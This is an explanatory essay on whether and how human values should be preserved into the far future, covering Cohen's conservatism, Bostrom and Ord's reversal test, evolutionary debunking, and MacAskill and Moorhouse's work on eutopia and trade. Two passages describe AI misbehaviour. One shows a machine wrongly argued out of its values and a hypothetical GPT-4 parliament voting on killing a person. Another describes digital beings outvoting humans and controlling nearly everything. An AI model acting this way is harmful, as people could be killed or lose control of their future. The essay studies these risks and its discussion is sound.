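We might want to preserve particular things as well as values. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He argued that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. They can also value it because of its special relation to them. He also discussed, more briefly, the idea that some things should be accepted as given instead of treated as material to improve.

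Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as non-absolute, so a large enough improvement can still justify a replacement. If V is the value of what exists, N the value of the replacement and k the strength of the bias, someone with Cohen's attitude replaces the old thing only if

N > V + k

With V at 100 and k at 10, they would refuse a replacement worth 105 and accept one worth 115. Someone who cared only about the total would accept both. The difference matters if humanity is to be replaced. Someone who wants only to maximize happiness has no objection in principle to slightly happier successors, while Cohen's attitude gives a reason to refuse them.

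Someone with that attitude gives up 5 units of value each time they refuse the replacement worth 105. One critic accepts that people would not want to exchange their loved ones for strangers they would get on with even better. But he thinks this shows only that love distorts people's preferences, in a fortunate way, and not that existing things deserve everyone's protection.

Other philosophers try to explain Cohen's examples without his principle. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests counting a thing's history as part of its value. A new cathedral may be more beautiful than an old one but lacks the old one's centuries of use, so it may not be worth more overall. The paper allows that people may still have stronger reason to preserve historic things than to bring about more of them.

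Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, and that losing them hurts. This gives a reason to keep a thing that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. It explains why present people should not have to give up what they love, but it would give their distant descendants no reason to keep something that nobody cared about any more. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) instead bases the reason on certain properties of the things themselves, and claims that this avoids having to defend a preference for the status quo.

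### The reversal test

The experience machine studies suggested that people often prefer whatever they already have. In 2006 Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect this bias in moral arguments. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask them whether it would also be bad to decrease it. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. If they can't, they may be biased towards what exists.

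Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. People who oppose raising it usually don't want to lower it either. There can be good reasons for this. For example, evolution may have settled on a good balance, or the change itself may be costly or risky.

They added a second test for people who offer such explanations. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brains slightly, and people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to keep intelligence where it was. A person who would let it rise in this case has trouble explaining why raising it directly would be wrong, unless they object to the method or the risk.

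The same test applies to boredom. Someone who opposes making people slightly less prone to boredom should say whether it would be good to make them slightly more prone to it. Our present tendency to get bored presumably suited hunter-gatherers who lived for a few decades, and it would be surprising if the same tendency were also best for people who lived for thousands of years. The test is therefore a good argument against preserving human nature in every detail.

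The test is a weaker argument against Yudkowsky's claim about omissions, because someone can accept a 10% change in how easily people get bored, in either direction, and still think that removing boredom entirely would be a disaster. It also does not refute Cohen, who openly preferred existing things and tried to justify the preference. But he defends particular valuable things, and it is not obvious that a level of boredom is one of them.

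### Whether evolution discredits human values

A more radical objection is that people should not trust their values at all, given where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce this kind of argument with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave them a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but they no longer have any reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill:

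1. Natural selection shaped people's values.
2. It favoured values that helped people reproduce, whether or not they were correct.
3. So people's values are unjustified.

Some philosophers apply this argument to all moral values and others only to certain ones. Singer and de Lazari-Radek use it against selfishness but think it leaves concern for everyone's good intact. Joshua Greene thinks it weakens moral rules, such as those against using people, more than it weakens concern for consequences. If these selective arguments succeed, a good future would need to preserve fewer values than Frankena's list suggests. A version that discredits all moral values gives no such guidance because, as Dale and Saad point out, it would equally discredit any judgement about what should replace them.

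The argument also assumes that there are moral truths independent of what people care about. Sharon Street used it to argue that moral truths instead depend on people's own attitudes. On that view, values aren't mistaken just because a different history would have produced different ones, any more than the rules of etiquette are. Yudkowsky admitted that human values came from a stupid process, but said he became less ashamed of his "provincial" values once he realised that the ones he thought universal had the same origin. Dale and Saad doubt that treating morality as dependent on attitudes removes the whole difficulty, partly because claims about the nature of morality may have evolutionary explanations too.

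People can also reject a value by their own standards after learning where it came from. Dale and Saad imagine that humans turn out to be prejudiced against digital minds, and that the prejudice reflects which partners their ancestors benefited from cooperating with. Many people who learned this would want to drop the prejudice. Debunking arguments like this one are part of the metamorals that coherent extrapolated volition would use.

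A machine could easily go too far in revising its values. Dale and Saad describe one that learns to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins, then decides that love for friends and family has the same origins and rejects that too. They think a machine should err on the side of changing its values too little. People can still correct a machine that has failed to learn from a good argument, but a safe machine that accepts a bad argument may become dangerous before anyone can correct it.

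One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which would act only when most or all of its members agreed. In an illustration of the idea, three copies of GPT-4 take the roles of a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them fabricated evidence against the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. If each member had an independent 10% chance of voting for the killing, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 10%, so the method depends on real differences between members. It also suits only decisions for which doing nothing is safe, which rules out driving on a motorway.

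### The charge of parochialism

Yudkowsky imagined a critic who calls him a bigot. The critic can picture a galaxy full of beings who are nothing like humans but find great value in their own goals, and sees no reason to bind them to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". Yudkowsky sympathised because he grew up on the same science fiction, in which villains enslave aliens for looking different and heroes accept every kind of mind.

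He replied that this openness is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser does not want the future to be strange and varied. People who imagine aliens they would happily leave in charge usually give those aliens feelings, curiosity, freedom and a dislike of endless repetition. These traits seem universal only because nearly everyone takes them for granted. So anyone who wants a wonderfully strange future has to make sure that something in that future still wants it.

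The reply works well against people who would accept any future so long as it was different, but less well against someone who names the specific features that matter, such as happiness and freedom, and sees no need for the rest of human nature. That person also wants the future to inherit some human values, but far fewer than Yudkowsky does.

The reply also doesn't settle who should have a say. Under coherent extrapolated volition, only humans do. Dale and Saad mention the alternative of including every being whose interests matter morally, which might include animals and digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill see dangers either way. Treating conscious digital beings as property could be a moral disaster. But if digital beings had full voting rights and multiplied much faster than humans, they would soon control nearly everything, and on some moral views almost all that matters could then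 be lost.

### People as one another's paperclip maximisers

Yudkowsky feared machines with slightly wrong values. *An Even Deeper Atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines whether the same reasoning should make people fear one another. Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" for Yudkowsky's refusal to trust that nature or intelligence will produce good outcomes by itself. The "even deeper" atheism of the title extends this distrust to other people's values.

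If value is fragile between any two agents, it is also fragile between two people. In that case, if their values still differed slightly after long reflection, each person's ideal future would be nearly worthless to the other, much like a universe full of paperclips.

Suppose two people each reflect on 100 independent questions, such as how to trade happiness against freedom, and have a 95% chance of agreeing on each. Their chance of agreeing on all of them is

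0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If disagreement on any one question is enough to ruin a future, they will almost certainly regard each other's best futures as failures. If only five of the questions are that serious, they have a 77% chance of agreeing on all five. The conclusion therefore depends on how many questions are that serious, and the same difficulty arose with fragility in machines.

One possible answer is that people might reach the same values if they reflected for long enough, perhaps because their brains share the same basic design. Carlsmith treats this as a convenient factual assumption that would need evidence. He also notes that much of what people want is partial, such as pleasure, status and safety for themselves and their families. These desires might fade after reflection, or people might fully satisfy them with few resources and then turn to wider concerns. But if satisfying some desires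 with few resources makes differences between people's values less dangerous, it might do the same for differences between the values of people and machines.

Another response is that the real danger is one agent, human or machine, gaining overwhelming power. People have lived with others who do not share their values for thousands of years, with the help of laws, property and rival centres of power. A commenter on Carlsmith's argument made a related point about population growth, which also adds people with different values. If that alone made existing people worse off, they should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, but the commenter doubted that they would be better off. Other people bring trade and new ideas as well as competition. This reassurance depends on nobody being able to take everything, so it applies to powerful machines only if they can't either.

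### How good a future could be

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar worry without assuming that machines take over. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future is at least half as good as that, and a "eutopia" is at least 90% as good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test these definitions on what they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future could miss most of the value that was possible, even though many readers would call it nearly perfect. There might be far too few people, for example, or they might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. If diversity matters, a future of excellent but identical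 lives would also have a serious flaw, which the people living in it might not notice.

A moral view is "easygoing" if many likely futures would be mostly great by its standards, and "fussy" if very few would. Linear views, on which value rises in proportion to the resources used well, are fussy because a mostly great future would have to use most of the reachable universe in the right way. Views that limit how good a future can be are often fussy too. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's share is so small that its contribution still rises almost in proportion to the resources it uses.

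Even someone who doesn't know which view is right has to decide how much to risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. The table compares the options under three of their illustrative views, with eutopia worth 1, extinction worth 0 and dystopia as bad as the worst feasible future.

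| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Good and bad both have limits | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Only good has a limit | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Averaging the three rows makes sense only if one unit means the same thing in each row. The average of the rows as given overwhelmingly favours caution, because dystopia is so terrible on the last view. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that a second way of matching the scales makes the ambitious option much better, and a third makes the two options nearly equal. They draw no firm conclusion about which to choose.

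### Two points against seventy-two

MacAskill uses a simple calculation to argue that making good futures better may be as urgent as preventing extinction. Let S be the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, and F the average value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value is S × F. He assumes for illustration that S is 80% and F is 10%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add

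(1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 2 percentage points

while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 72 percentage points

which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk of catastrophe entirely.

The result follows from assuming that F is much lower than S. If both were 80%, the two improvements would be worth the same. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be, and that humanity will probably get there if it survives, should therefore reject MacAskill's comparison. The comparison is also between complete solutions, which nobody can provide. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that people may not know how to improve the long-term future, so he claims only that the two goals have roughly similar priority.

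### Hopes for agreement and trade

F, the expected value of the future given survival as a share of what it could be, need not be low just because very good futures are rare. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will aim for the best futures in the same way. MacAskill once put F at less than 1%. Arguments for agreement and trade led him to raise his estimate to about 10%, and after further thought he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

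A surprising number of readers of early drafts were more hopeful, and thought even a dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was valuable and want to bring it about. People already agree widely about health, wealth and freedom, and with superintelligent advisers they could correct factual mistakes and examine moral arguments far more thoroughly.

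Forethought argues that present agreement about values may be a poor guide to future agreement. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who want different things can agree on them. Once everybody has plenty of both, a hedonist and someone who values achievement will want quite different futures. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

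It is also unclear whether people would act on what their advisers told them. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that most people would not want to follow it. If there isn't, different people have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Greater wealth might make people more generous, since they can spend only so much on themselves, but billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

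This case against agreement between people may also apply to a single person. If small differences survive any amount of reflection, one person's conclusions might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, and "the values I would have after reflection" would not pick out a single set of values. Forethought's essay accepts that someone who denies objective moral truth faces many such choices about how to reflect. But if that person would be content with any of the results, a wider range of futures would be good by their standards than the essay suggests.

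Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who disagree. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible across all the galaxies humanity could affect. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the small group gets the rest, both get nearly everything they want. People could also create things that satisfy two views at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

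Trade helps much less when both sides want as much as possible of different things. Two groups who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, even though their values look similar. The essay's rough guess is that if 1 in 1,000 people is altruistic, altruists will make up about 1 in 100 of the people whose wants keep growing with their resources. Without good trades, these altruists might control only about 1% of what they need, and not all of them would have the right values.

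Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in, and if bad things matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up a lot. They also favour giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this could give many people a nearly ideal future and leave almost all the resources for everyone else.
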